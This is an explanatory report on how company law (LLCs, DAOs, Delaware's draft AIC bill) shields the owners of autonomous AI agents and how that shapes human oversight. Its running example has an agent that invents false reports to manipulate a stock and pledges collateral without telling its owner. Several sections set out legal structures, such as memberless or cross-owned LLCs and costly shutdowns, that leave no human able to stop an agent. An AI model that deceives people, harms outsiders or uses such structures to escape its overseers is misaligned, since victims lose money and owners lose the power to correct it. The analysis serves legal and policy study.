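# Liability wrappers for autonomous AI agents and their effect on human oversight

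## What is a liability wrapper for an AI agent?

A liability wrapper is a legal entity, usually a company, through which an AI agent holds assets, makes contracts and answers lawsuits, while the people behind the agent risk only the money they put in. An AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions, such as making payments or signing contracts, without a person approving each one. Kolt (2026) says such systems act "with only limited human involvement". Some already run small businesses. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Luna, an agent that sets prices, manages inventory and hires staff for a shop in San Francisco. When an agent works through a company, company law helps determine who pays for harm the agent causes without being told to.

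Suppose an investor with $5 million forms a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware and puts $250,000 into it. She opens a brokerage account in the LLC's name and gives an AI agent control of it, with the instruction to make money. The agent bets that the shares of a small drug maker will fall. It then posts false reports, under dozens of invented names, that the firm's main product has failed a trial. The price drops, and several hundred shareholders sell in a panic, losing $2 million in total. None of them had ever heard of the LLC. This is misaligned conduct, meaning harmful action by an agent that its owner or developer did not intend. The example ignores any profit from the bet and assumes that a court awards the shareholders their whole loss.

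The judgment runs against the LLC. The shareholders collect its $250,000, which is 12.5 cents for each dollar they lost, and bear the other $1.75 million themselves. The investor keeps $4.75 million. Without the LLC the brokerage account would have been her own, and so would the debt, and she would have paid all $2 million. How much the LLC matters depends on what its owner has outside it:

| Owner's total wealth | Victims collect without the LLC | Victims collect with the LLC |
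|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2 million | $250,000 |
| $600,000 | at most $600,000 | $250,000 |
| $250,000 | at most $250,000 | $250,000 |

The owner in the bottom row is judgment-proof either way, meaning she has too few assets to pay for the harm she causes. Hansmann and Kraakman observed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that unlimited liability only moves the limit back to the point of personal bankruptcy. A wrapper therefore makes the most difference for rich owners, and the richest owner of a small company is often another company.

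The middle column assumes that a court would hold the investor responsible for what her software did, which lawyers mostly expect. AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents*, and the law attributes their acts to the people or firms that use them. A Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* recounts. A California statute now stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Even without that defense, the shareholders might still have to show that the investor was careless. The airline lost its argument because the chatbot was not a separate entity, but company law does treat an LLC as separate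 from its owner, so an owner who blames the LLC has a legal basis that the airline lacked.

### The company as a legal person

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) lists rights such as owning property and suing, and duties such as paying taxes, keeping contracts and answering for wrongful conduct. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) use a narrower test in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, where a legal person must be able to make contracts through designated managers and have a designated pool of assets from which its creditors can collect. The investor and her LLC both pass this test. The agent fails it, even if it does all the work, because the account it trades from belongs to the LLC.

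Limited liability means that owners lose at most what they invested when the entity cannot pay its debts. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the debts of an LLC belong to the LLC alone, whether they come from a contract or from a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud). No member (the law's term for an owner) owes them "solely by reason of being a member". Limited liability "does not mean no liability" (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Count AIs*), since an owner can be liable for other reasons. If the investor had told the agent to spread rumors, the shareholders could sue her for her own wrong. In some cases courts will also make owners pay an entity's debts, which lawyers call veil piercing.

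The LLC also shields its assets from the investor's personal creditors. Suppose the agent behaves perfectly, but the investor has guaranteed a $6 million loan to her brother's restaurant, which closes. The bank can go after her savings but not the LLC's brokerage account. The Delaware Code lets a member's personal creditor obtain only a charging order, which is a right to receive whatever the LLC would otherwise have paid the member.

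This legal separation of an entity's assets from those of its owners is called asset partitioning. Hansmann and Kraakman call the protection of the entity from its owners' creditors "affirmative" partitioning, and the protection of owners from the entity's creditors "defensive". Most writing on companies concentrates on the defensive kind, but Hansmann and Kraakman consider the affirmative kind the essential one because the parties could not in practice create it by contract. It also saves effort, since a broker who deals with the LLC needs to study only one account and can ignore the brother's restaurant. If the investor traded in her own name, the broker and the bank would compete for the same assets.

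However, partitioning does not stop the investor from taking money out of the pool. The investor could withdraw profits every month, leaving far less in the account by the time anyone sues. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that owners may drain a company that is nearing insolvency, and that the legal doctrines against this are "by no means perfectly effective".

Another motive for partitioning is to protect the owner from the AI agent. Arbel and colleagues expect that people will trust agents only partly and will not want to give them unlimited access to their bank accounts. The investor's $250,000 caps both what the agent can waste and what its victims can collect. The cap is therefore a safety measure, though it protects the owner first.

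### LLCs and DAOs

The LLC suits software because the law lets its organizers decide almost all of its internal arrangements in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this agreement can make a program's output legally binding. Some business owners are already paid under formulas that software computes and no human follows in detail. The investor's agreement could likewise require the LLC to place whatever trades the agent selects.

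A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group or fund governed through code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Participants typically hold tokens that carry votes. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California adopted a description of DAOs as letting unrelated parties use such code without a "centralized coordinating authority". That describes a way of organizing people, and a DAO may or may not also have its own legal entity.

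People who don't form a legal entity can end up with less protection than the investor. In the Ooki case, the regulator said the founders had moved their trading platform from an LLC to a DAO because they believed this would put it out of reach of US law. The judge held that the regulator could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association. JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles* reports that in a case against Lido DAO, an affiliated company argued that Lido was autonomous software and that nobody could sue it. The court let the case go ahead on the theory that Lido was a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, so Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* warns that tokenholders who take an active part in governance may have to pay. The ruling came at an early stage, and the plaintiff could still lose. But if the investor and 49 friends had pooled their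 $250,000 in an unregistered DAO, the drug maker's shareholders could have tried to recover the missing $1.75 million from the friends.

A DAO becomes a liability wrapper only when its organizers give it a suitable legal form. Since 2024, Wyoming has offered one such form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists among the entities available to DAOs.

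### Lenders and strangers

Now suppose the investor had put in only $150,000 and the LLC had borrowed the other $100,000 from its broker. Before lending, the broker can ask what the agent may trade. It can charge more interest, cap the agent's positions or require the investor to guarantee the loan personally, which Delaware law allows. If it also takes the account as collateral, it recovers its $100,000 first, since secured lenders rank ahead of tort victims in bankruptcy, and the shareholders recover 7.5 cents on the dollar instead of 12.5.

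The broker is a voluntary creditor because it chose to deal with the LLC and could charge for the risk. The shareholders are accident victims, a term used here for anyone an entity harms without having dealt with them. They had no chance to bargain for a guarantee or even to learn that the agent existed.

This difference weakens the usual justification for limited liability. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) criticized as incomplete the theory that creditors are well placed to bear a company's risks because they have better information. One reason is that the theory doesn't explain why investors should not have to put in more money for involuntary creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability against lenders and suppliers but drop it against tort victims. They argue that an owner who does not bear the full cost of accidents will spend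 too little on preventing them. The same reasoning applies directly to how much an owner spends on watching an agent.

Schley calls this a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. The objection is fair for large corporations, which have assets and insurance, but weaker for a company worth $250,000 whose agent can do $2 million of damage in an afternoon.

### Developer, deployer and member

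Oversight means the money and attention people devote to choosing, testing, restricting, monitoring and stopping an agent. Several people could have prevented the false reports, at different times and with different tools.

The developer, the firm that built the underlying model, could have trained and tested it to refuse market manipulation. It can also look for misuse across all its customers, but it probably knows little about this one brokerage account. The deployer, the person or firm that puts the agent to work, writes its instructions, sets its permissions and can switch it off. A rule that the agent may trade but not post online would have been enough here. The member supplies the capital and decides how much to risk. In Delaware, she can also demand information about the LLC's business and finances, subject to any limits in the operating agreement.

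The investor is both deployer and member. In a larger fund with forty members, a hired manager might read every log while the members never see one. The manager could then stop the agent, but the members, whose money is at stake, could not.

A wrapper protects members, deployers and developers to different degrees. Under Delaware law, members do not owe the LLC's debts, and a deployer who manages the LLC does not owe them merely for running it, though she is still liable for her own carelessness. The developer is usually not part of the LLC, so its liability depends on other law that courts are still working out. In a case about Workday's hiring software, a court reasoned that the vendor's tools could function as the employer's agent, and Frankfurt Kurnit read this as a sign that AI vendors can be directly liable. An LLC with few assets might make developers more likely to be sued, since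 victims who cannot collect from the LLC have reason to pursue someone with more money.

That changes if the developer, or any other large firm, owns the wrapper. Brakel describes a firm that sets up an AI entity, has it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and lets it fail when things go wrong. Brakel raises this as an objection to legal personhood for AI, but it applies equally to an ordinary subsidiary with an agent inside.

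### Wrappers with owners, wrappers without, and rights for AI

The investor's LLC has a human owner, but many US states let people form an LLC without disclosing who owns it. Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, that AIs would run and identified humans would own. The owners would have to appear in a public record, and each of the A-corp's acts would carry a digital certificate that leads back to them. Stan (2026) explains in *Delaware AIC* that Delaware's draft bill would create another form, an entity for an AI agent that could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits.

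A wrapper can also have no owner. Bayern describes a "zero-member LLC", in which the last member leaves and the operating agreement lets software direct the company from then on. Under the model statute behind more than twenty states' LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern reads that as a default that the operating agreement can change. If the investor had left her LLC this way, the shareholders could still claim its $250,000, but there would be no member to lose that money or ask for the records. Bayern doubts that the difference between the two kinds of company matters much, because a sole member may never use the authority she has on paper. It does matter for oversight, because even a passive member has $250,000 to lose.

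Neither kind of wrapper grants rights to the AI. The legal person is the company, and the agent is software that operates it. Some organizations want rights for the AI itself. Brakel distinguishes the "thin" personhood of companies, chiefly the ability to own property, contract and sue, from the "thick" personhood of human citizens, which includes political rights such as the vote. Brakel reports that the United Foundation for AI Rights is asking for the thick kind. Such campaigns rest largely on the possibility that AI systems can suffer. The case for wrappers does not, and Arbel and colleagues say explicitly that their argument does not depend on AIs being conscious.

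Arbel and colleagues would let A-corp owners keep limited liability, in part because it would attract people to a legal form that ties an agent's acts to a named human. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports two researchers' warning that such companies could hold corporate rights and escape accountability by cloning themselves. A wrapper gives people like the drug maker's shareholders a defendant to name and a fund to claim against. It may also leave people like the investor with less to lose, and so less reason to watch the agent.

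## Can an AI agent already act through an LLC or a DAO?

An AI agent can already run a company that a person owns. The investor with the $250,000 LLC needed no new law to put an agent in charge of the company's brokerage account. Lawyers disagree about whether she could then leave the company and make it a zero-member LLC. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that this is possible.

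### Bayern's four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure. For the investor it would go like this:

1. She forms an LLC, files the paperwork with the state and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to whatever actions the software selects.
3. She transfers to the LLC any equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property rights in it.
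4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC would still own the brokerage account, and the operating agreement would still commit it to the agent's trades.

In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues call the premise behind the second step the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". They argue that an operating agreement can adopt the state or behavior of any physical system as the acts of the company. Ordinary contracts already do something similar. A buyer and a seller of heating oil can agree on whatever price an exchange publishes on March 1, and a court enforcing the contract looks up the number. An operating agreement could likewise refer to a list of trades that a program produces each morning, as long as a court can verify the list afterwards.

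The program therefore doesn't have to be intelligent, and the legal arrangement includes no test of whether it is competent or safe. In *Business Law Beyond Business*, Bayern remarks that a dog could control a company if the operating agreement specified conditions that the dog could trigger.

One objection, suggested by Lauren Scholz's work on algorithmic contracts, is that an agreement to do whatever software decides may be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the drafter can add as much detail as necessary. A more practical difficulty is that a company loses by default if it ignores a lawsuit. Bayern proposes that the founder retain a lawyer from the start whose only power is to respond to lawsuits.

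The founder need not give up the profits on the $250,000. Bayern describes memberless companies that pay people who hold an economic interest but have no vote. The founder could resign as a member and keep a right to the agent's trading gains. She would still have a reason to watch the agent, but no authority under the operating agreement to stop it.

### Can an LLC survive without members?

Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic on this point, objects mainly to the fourth step. New York law defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company without members stops being an LLC. Bayern answers that the same sentence allows exceptions where the context requires them, and that another section of the law provides for periods without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members. Lawyers keep such "shelf" companies until a client needs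 one.

That seems enough to show that an LLC can exist without members, but not that it can trade for thirty years without them, since a shelf company does nothing while it waits. Bayern accepts the difference but points out that Scherer's definitional argument would rule out both the idle company and the trading one.

The dispute is then about how long an LLC can exist without members. New York allows 180 days unless the operating agreement sets a different period. Virginia has no default limit. Bayern reads the model statute's 90-day limit as a default that an operating agreement can change. Scherer disagrees, arguing that an agreement can't decide when an LLC must dissolve because the statute doesn't expressly authorize that. Bayern replies that an agreement can change any rule except those the statute lists as mandatory, and the 90-day rule isn't on that list. The drafters' official comment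 supports Bayern here, since it treats only dissolution by a court or a state agency as mandatory.

Even if Scherer is right about the 90 days, dissolution would only start a period of winding up, in which the company pays its debts, sells its property and can still sue. Winding up can take years, and Bayern suggests that software could direct it too. The Wyoming Legislature's *Dissolution and Winding Up* leaves less room for this. If a dissolved LLC has no members, the legal representative of the last member may take over with the powers of a sole manager. If the representative declines, the people entitled to the company's distributions can appoint someone. A human could therefore replace the agent, although the statute doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

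Scherer objects more broadly that courts would reject the whole arrangement as absurd. Bayern asks how the question would ever reach a court. Suppose a robot-controlled LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors find out and sue. Bayern doubts that they have any claim, and asks who would benefit if a judge undid the sale.

Wyoming's ordinary LLC law partly supports this point. A member can ask a court to dissolve a company whose activities are unlawful. A member or former member can also seek dissolution over illegal or fraudulent conduct, but only by managers or controlling members, and a memberless LLC may have neither. The drug maker's shareholders can't seek dissolution on either ground. They could still sue the LLC for money, and the state could still act against it, but most of the people entitled to seek its dissolution would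 have left.

Bayern also notes that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole, and now nobody objects to it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a one-person company still has a human owner. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, wrote that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern's 2019 essay sets aside whether such companies are desirable and predicts how judges would read the statutes, which legislatures could still change.

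### Members who cannot interfere

Suppose a court did insist on members. Bayern has two ways to supply them without giving anyone control.

The first is cross-ownership. The investor forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC is then the other's only member, so neither has a human member. Corporate law restricts a similar arrangement by denying votes to shares that a corporation holds in itself through a subsidiary, because directors could use such shares to entrench themselves. LLC statutes typically contain no such rule.

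The second method keeps human members but makes it nearly impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose operating agreement requires 990 votes for any new decision. Any eleven members could block a change, and Bayern would pay twenty to promise to vote no on everything. A simpler version needs just four people who like the project and agree to interfere only if all four consent.

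Bayern contrasts these structures with an LLC whose founder stays on as sole member. Bayern calls that arrangement "fragile" because the founder can by default rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's gains. For anyone worried about misaligned conduct, this fragility is an advantage because it allows the founder to stop the agent. A law that merely required every LLC to have a member would not guarantee that anyone could stop the agent.

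Such a law would also be easy to avoid. Operating agreements are private, so outsiders may never learn how a company makes decisions, and a dishonest founder could name a false member. Founders can also choose the state where they form a company, and US courts apply that state's law to the company's internal affairs. One permissive state could therefore let founders across the country avoid stricter laws elsewhere.

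Gervais and Nay took up the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (*Science*, 2023). They use "interspecific" to describe a legal system that includes a new "species" of legal subject: nonhuman entities that humans don't direct. They argue that wrapping AI in a legal form could reduce undesired behavior, partly by defining a target for legal action. They also want developers to train agents to follow the law and to build other AI systems that check compliance.

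In *AIs could soon run businesses*, their popular version for Technical.ly, Gervais and Nay warn that an AI-run LLC trading in digital currencies could be hard to regulate. But they expect business partners' demands to help, because companies commonly require one another to carry liability insurance, and an agent with a policy to maintain would have an incentive to obey the law. Accident victims like the drug maker's shareholders, unlike landlords and suppliers, cannot insist on a policy.

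### Wyoming and the Marshall Islands

DAOs raise the reverse problem, because they often have many people but no company, which can leave those people personally liable. In 2021 Wyoming created a special kind of LLC for them. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* defines a DAO as an LLC whose articles of organization (the founding document filed with the state) declare it to be one. The articles must identify any smart contract that the DAO uses to run itself. A smart contract is code, usually on a blockchain, that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement.

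The original law let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" DAO, in which the smart contract had the power to manage the organization. Such a DAO still needed at least one member and a registered agent in the state to accept legal papers. Its code also had to be updatable.

A year later, the Wyoming Legislature's *Senate File No. SF0068* (2022) dropped the purely algorithmic category, so members now always share in management. It also added a lack of human control as a ground for dissolving a DAO, and that clause remains in the current text in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-114*. The Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* follows much of Wyoming's wording and also requires human control, but still allows algorithmic management.

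| | Ordinary Wyoming LLC | Wyoming DAO | Marshall Islands DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members leave | Dissolves after 90 days | Dissolves | Dissolves |
| No human controls it | Not a ground for dissolution | Dissolves | Registrar can order dissolution |
| Who can ask a court to dissolve it | Members and, on some grounds, former members | Any interested party | Any interested party, if further efforts would be futile |

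The bottom row matters to people like the drug maker's shareholders. As interested parties, they could plausibly have asked a court to dissolve the investor's LLC if it had been a Wyoming DAO with no human in control.

The Marshall Islands also requires each DAO to report the identity of anyone who holds at least 25% of the membership interests or votes or, if nobody holds that much, of whoever has effective control. The DAO must file this report, which includes the person's passport number and blockchain wallet addresses, at formation and again every year. The Act names a single private company, MIDAO Directory Services, as registered agent.

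Neither DAO law defines control. A tokenholder who could vote to change the code, but has never read it, might qualify as having control. The investor could perhaps meet the requirement by keeping the password to the agent's account, without ever logging in. These laws rule out Bayern's ownerless company, but they require only that a person be able to intervene, not that the person monitor the agent. They are also optional, so a Wyoming founder who wants no humans involved can form an ordinary LLC and argue about how the 90-day rule applies.

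The Wyoming and Marshall Islands laws were written with smart contracts in mind, and an AI agent is harder to predict than fixed code. Members who wanted an agent to run their DAO could write a smart contract that executes whatever the agent decides. Suppose their articles ban betting against shares, and the agent orders such a bet anyway. In Wyoming, the smart contract generally prevails over conflicting articles, whereas the founding document prevails in the Marshall Islands. Members who hope to restrain an agent with written rules would therefore be better off under Marshall Islands law.

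The Bahamas' *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* takes a more direct approach. It defines a "responsible person" for each registered DAO, who must answer for the DAO's activities. That person has a reason to watch the DAO as well as the power to act. But the definition uses "person" rather than "natural person", so a company may be able to fill the role.

### European companies

Bayern and five coauthors also looked for equivalents in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and found most legal systems less open-ended than American LLC law. A German limited company (GmbH) needs at least one member when it is formed, but it can lose that member later, for example by acquiring its own shares or inheriting them when the sole owner dies.

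German lawyers have argued about the resulting *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since 1915. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves, though some consider it illegal and a few think it could last forever. One argument for the prevailing view is that a company with no members has no body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that this argument is much weaker once an autonomous system can make them. Their reply doesn't address the other arguments, such as the worry that founders would use memberless companies to evade the separate law on foundations. A German founder would therefore need courts to abandon the prevailing view, whereas a New York founder could point to the wording of the statute.

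*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) avoids this difficulty by keeping an owner. Brensing, who works with the AGI Rights Project, proposes two companies. An AI system would handle the daily business of an operating company. A holding company, controlled by a human, would own and direct the operating company, with a veto and the power to shut it down. Brensing favors Cyprus or Malta, where one company can serve as the director of another. The operating company would publish quarterly reports, undergo annual audits and spend half its net profits on research, legal work and advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities.

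Brensing says that the holding company would ultimately be liable, but limited liability would normally protect it, as it does any owner. Brensing's answer to this objection relies on veil piercing. A written guarantee from the holding company would be more dependable, though victims could still collect only what the holding company had.

The plan could also discourage intervention. Brensing considers cooperation between humans and AI systems a sounder basis than control, and wants "arbitrary" shutdowns to carry reputational and legal costs. A director who only suspected that an agent had started spreading rumors about a drug maker might therefore hesitate to shut it down. Severe violations would trigger automatic suspension, but someone would first have to detect them. Brensing says a pilot in Cyprus is under development, so the design has no operating record yet.

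### Forming and owning an agent's LLC

In the summer of 2025, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said that agents could raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules (Government Technology, *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*). She then asked whether the state should let them. A year later, she and Nay responded by proposing a separate legal form for agents in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026).

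Delaware and Wyoming require only limited human involvement in an LLC. The Delaware Code requires at least one "authorized person" to sign the certificate of formation, and the company must have a registered agent. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 48* also requires every LLC to give its registered agent the name of a natural person as a contact, who can be an employee or a designated agent and need not own any of the company. The Wyoming Legislature's *Formation, Articles of Organization and Other Filings* similarly requires one person to sign as organizer.

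None of this contradicts Bayern, whose first step has a human founder doing the paperwork. The continuing requirements constrain an AI agent more. A Wyoming LLC that loses its registered agent has 60 days after the state's notice to find another before it forfeits its articles, and it can also forfeit them by ignoring a valid subpoena. These rules let the state close a company that has stopped responding. An AI agent that paid the company's bills and answered its mail would not trigger them, even if it behaved badly in other ways.

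Most people who want a company for an agent don't need Bayern's fourth step, because an ordinary LLC with an owner is enough. Meow and ClawBank (the business behind an agent called Manfred) market services of this kind. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own a membership interest in the LLC, though a vendor may describe the LLC as the agent's own company. The owner is whoever holds that interest, which could be the customer, the vendor or another company.

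A state filing could prove that an LLC connected to Manfred exists without identifying its owner. Delaware's certificate of formation has to give the company's name, registered office and registered agent, and the members decide whether to include anything else. The operating agreement would normally identify the members and show whether they can overrule the agent. Someone who buys an LLC for an agent should check that she is the member, because otherwise she may be funding an agent that only the vendor has the legal authority to stop.

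## What would the proposed laws for AI-run companies allow?

Proposed laws in Delaware and Argentina would allow companies run by AI agents. Delaware's draft bill would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with a single owner and an AI agent as manager, but would permit it only inside a supervised trial. Argentina's bill would let any type of company operate without human staff, with no trial beforehand. Neither is law yet. Nobody had introduced the Delaware draft in the legislature when Quinn wrote about it on November 19, 2026, and Argentina's bill was still before Congress in late September.

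### Delaware's single member

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2, 2026) would require every AIC to have exactly one member, which could be a person or a Delaware corporation, LLC, limited partnership or statutory trust. The member would choose an AI agent as manager, and the agent would run the business. The draft defines such an agent as software that works toward predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention", so an owner who never looked at the agent's daily decisions would be using the AIC much as the definition describes.

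The member owes the AIC a duty of care, which could include watching the agent. But only the member may sue in the AIC's name, so a careless member would have to sue itself, unless a receiver or bankruptcy trustee took over the claim.

Bayern's ownerless company could not exist as an AIC, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the operating agreement can't change that. Two AICs also can't own each other. However, an ordinary Delaware LLC can be the member, and no clause requires a human to own that LLC. The draft does require a human "member representative" to act for the member, and the registered agent must keep that person's contact details. The representative doesn't owe the AIC's debts.

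The member can retrain the agent, replace it or dissolve the company at any time. But if the member only switches the agent off, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no agent for 30 days.

Utah and Idaho have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Delaware's draft wouldn't grant it either.

### The supervised trial

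A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which companies get selected exemptions from the law. Delaware's would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to finish its test. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

The investor with $5 million could not apply to the sandbox herself, because only Delaware entities may apply. She would first have to form a holding company, an ordinary LLC, which would apply and then become the AIC's member.

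The holding company would have to describe the risks to the public, its testing plan and how it would shut the test down. It could also ask for exemptions from state laws, regulations and licensing requirements. The agency that enforces a rule could refuse an exemption from it, and criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages would always apply. A committee would then have 30 days to decide on the application, with limited extensions. The draft comes closest to requiring oversight where it says the committee must consider whether the applicant has a sufficient plan to "test, monitor, assess, and terminate the innovation".

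The applicant must also swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent when the trial ends, or earlier if the state suspends it. The applicant doesn't have to demonstrate this ability, though the committee could require a demonstration before approval.

An AIC in the sandbox may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity that transacts with the AIC, and the draft's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell software to a hospital but not run Luna's shop, which sells to people who walk in. Before any deal, the AIC must tell the counterparty that it is part of a trial, that its owner has a liability shield and that Delaware doesn't endorse it. If the test fails, the holding company must report what it did to protect counterparties. The drug maker's shareholders are not counterparties,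 so they would get no warning, and the failure report would not have to mention them.

Record-keeping is much stricter than for an ordinary LLC. The agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The holding company must keep the test's business records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after it leaves the sandbox. The Secretary of State, who would run the sandbox, can inspect these records on request, and the holding company must promptly report adverse events. Records that reach the state would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, an exemption Quinn singles out as a transparency problem. A journalist investigating the false reports about the drug maker could not get the agent's logs from the state, though the shareholders could still seek them from the AIC in a lawsuit.

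The Secretary could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved. The grounds would include breaking the law, acting outside the approved purpose and harming the interests of the state. The Secretary could also act if he or she reasonably believed that a violation was about to happen. The company could appeal only to the committee, whose decision would be final.

These powers have a gap, because the listed grounds concern what the *participant* has done, and the participant is the holding company. If the agent posted the false reports on its own, a lawyer could argue that the holding company had done nothing to justify a suspension. The committee could easily fix this by adding grounds by rule. A creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General can also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC whose activities are unlawful, but that takes longer than an immediate suspension.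 Even after a suspension or dissolution, someone at the holding company would still have to switch off the software.

### How much money an AIC must hold

The member must put in enough cash, or securities that it can quickly turn into cash, to make the AIC "adequately capitalized". An AIC meets this test on a given date if it

1. can continue as a going concern,
2. has sufficient capital for its lines of business,
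3. can pay its debts as they fall due,
4. has total assets greater than its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount, and
5. holds cash or near-cash at least equal to that minimum.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum. The draft contains no figure or formula, so the minimum could be $5,000 or $5 million. The draft doesn't define "sufficient capital" either. A court might decide that $250,000 is too little for an agent that can do $2 million of damage, but the owner would only find out afterwards.

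Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and the investor's AIC starts with $250,000 in the bank and no debts, so it passes. The agent then pledges $180,000 to a broker as collateral for its bet against the drug maker. The draft doesn't count pledged money as cash, so the AIC now has only $70,000 in cash and fails the requirement, although it hasn't lost anything yet.

Failing the capital test directly affects the owner's legal protection. Whether such rules make owners more careful is a separate question.

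### When the liability shield fails

As in an ordinary LLC, the member doesn't owe the AIC's debts merely for being its member. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harmful act took place, the draft also doesn't let victims hold the member liable just because the AIC was only the member's instrument, or just because it was the member's agent.

The member can still end up paying in several ways:

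- The AIC was short of capital when the agent acted. Victims may then argue that it was the member's instrument or agent, though they still have to win that argument under ordinary law.
- The member used the AIC for fraud or for a "willful violation of law", however much capital the AIC had.
- The member caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's statement of purpose, a description of the business in its public certificate of formation.
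- The member's own conduct, such as negligence in setting the agent's permissions, makes it liable under other law.
- The member took money out of the AIC knowing that this would leave it short of capital.
- The AIC became short of capital, and the member didn't make up the difference.

In the example, the agent pledged the collateral before it posted the false reports, so the AIC was already short of cash when the agent caused the harm. The agent would have removed some of its owner's protection without telling anyone. A rule barring the agent from ever pledging more than $150,000 would have prevented this, so the capital test gives a well-advised owner a reason to restrict how the agent can use the money.

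The AIC's statement of purpose also gives her a reason to monitor its other activities. If that purpose was to trade listed shares, publishing medical news was arguably outside it, and the holding company would be liable if it should have noticed. An agent that manipulated prices purely through its trades would be harder to catch this way, because trading is within the purpose. The shareholders could argue that fraud is never within a lawful purpose, but the draft lists unlawful activity and activity outside the purpose as separate grounds for dissolution, which suggests that its drafters distinguished between them.

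The duty to make up missing capital could eliminate limited liability. The capital test counts contingent liabilities, meaning debts that depend on a future event such as a court ruling. If the shareholders' claims count at their full $2 million, the AIC needs more than $2.1 million in assets but has $250,000. The member would owe the AIC about $1.85 million. The draft lets creditors enforce that duty, so the shareholders would recover everything they lost.

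The member's duty to add capital seems to conflict with another clause, which says the member isn't liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely because it is the member. A judge could hold that the duty is a separate obligation, or that it covers ordinary business losses but not tort judgments. The principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, seems to have expected less liability for owners. He told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, that the AIC is like any limited liability company, which people form so that they are "not automatically liable" for its debts.

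Even if the shareholders won on this point, they might not collect much, because the member is the holding company. An applicant must prove when it applies that it is adequately capitalized, which on these numbers means having at least $100,000 of its own, but no clause requires the holding company to keep that money afterwards. If it did keep the $100,000, the shareholders would collect $350,000 in total, or 17.5 cents on the dollar. The holding company's own limited liability would protect the investor's other $4.65 million. The committee could ask her for a personal guarantee before approving the test, but the draft doesn't require one.

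### What the agent knows and intends

Fraud usually requires knowledge and intent, and a company could argue that its software has neither. To address this, Delaware's draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intends everything it does and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably foresee.

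These rules would help the drug maker's shareholders. The agent made up the failed trial, so they would not need an engineer to prove that it knew the reports were false. A fall in the share price was foreseeable, so the agent would be presumed to have intended that too. The AIC could offer evidence to the contrary, but that would be difficult because a capable model can derive a great deal that it never considered. A company is therefore presumed to know more when its agent is more capable.

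The presumption of knowledge covers the agent and the AIC, while the presumption of intent covers only the agent. Ordinary agency law would probably attribute the agent's intent to the AIC as well, since the agent acts for it. Neither presumption mentions the member, so the holding company would not be presumed to know or intend anything.

The definition of a "willful violation of law" might extend liability further. Under the draft, a violation is willful if the person committing it knew "or should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. That standard is closer to carelessness than to the usual meaning of willful. "Person" also includes the AI agent where the draft refers to the manager. The shareholders could therefore argue that the agent willfully broke securities law, that the holding company was using the AIC at the time, and that the holding company must pay.

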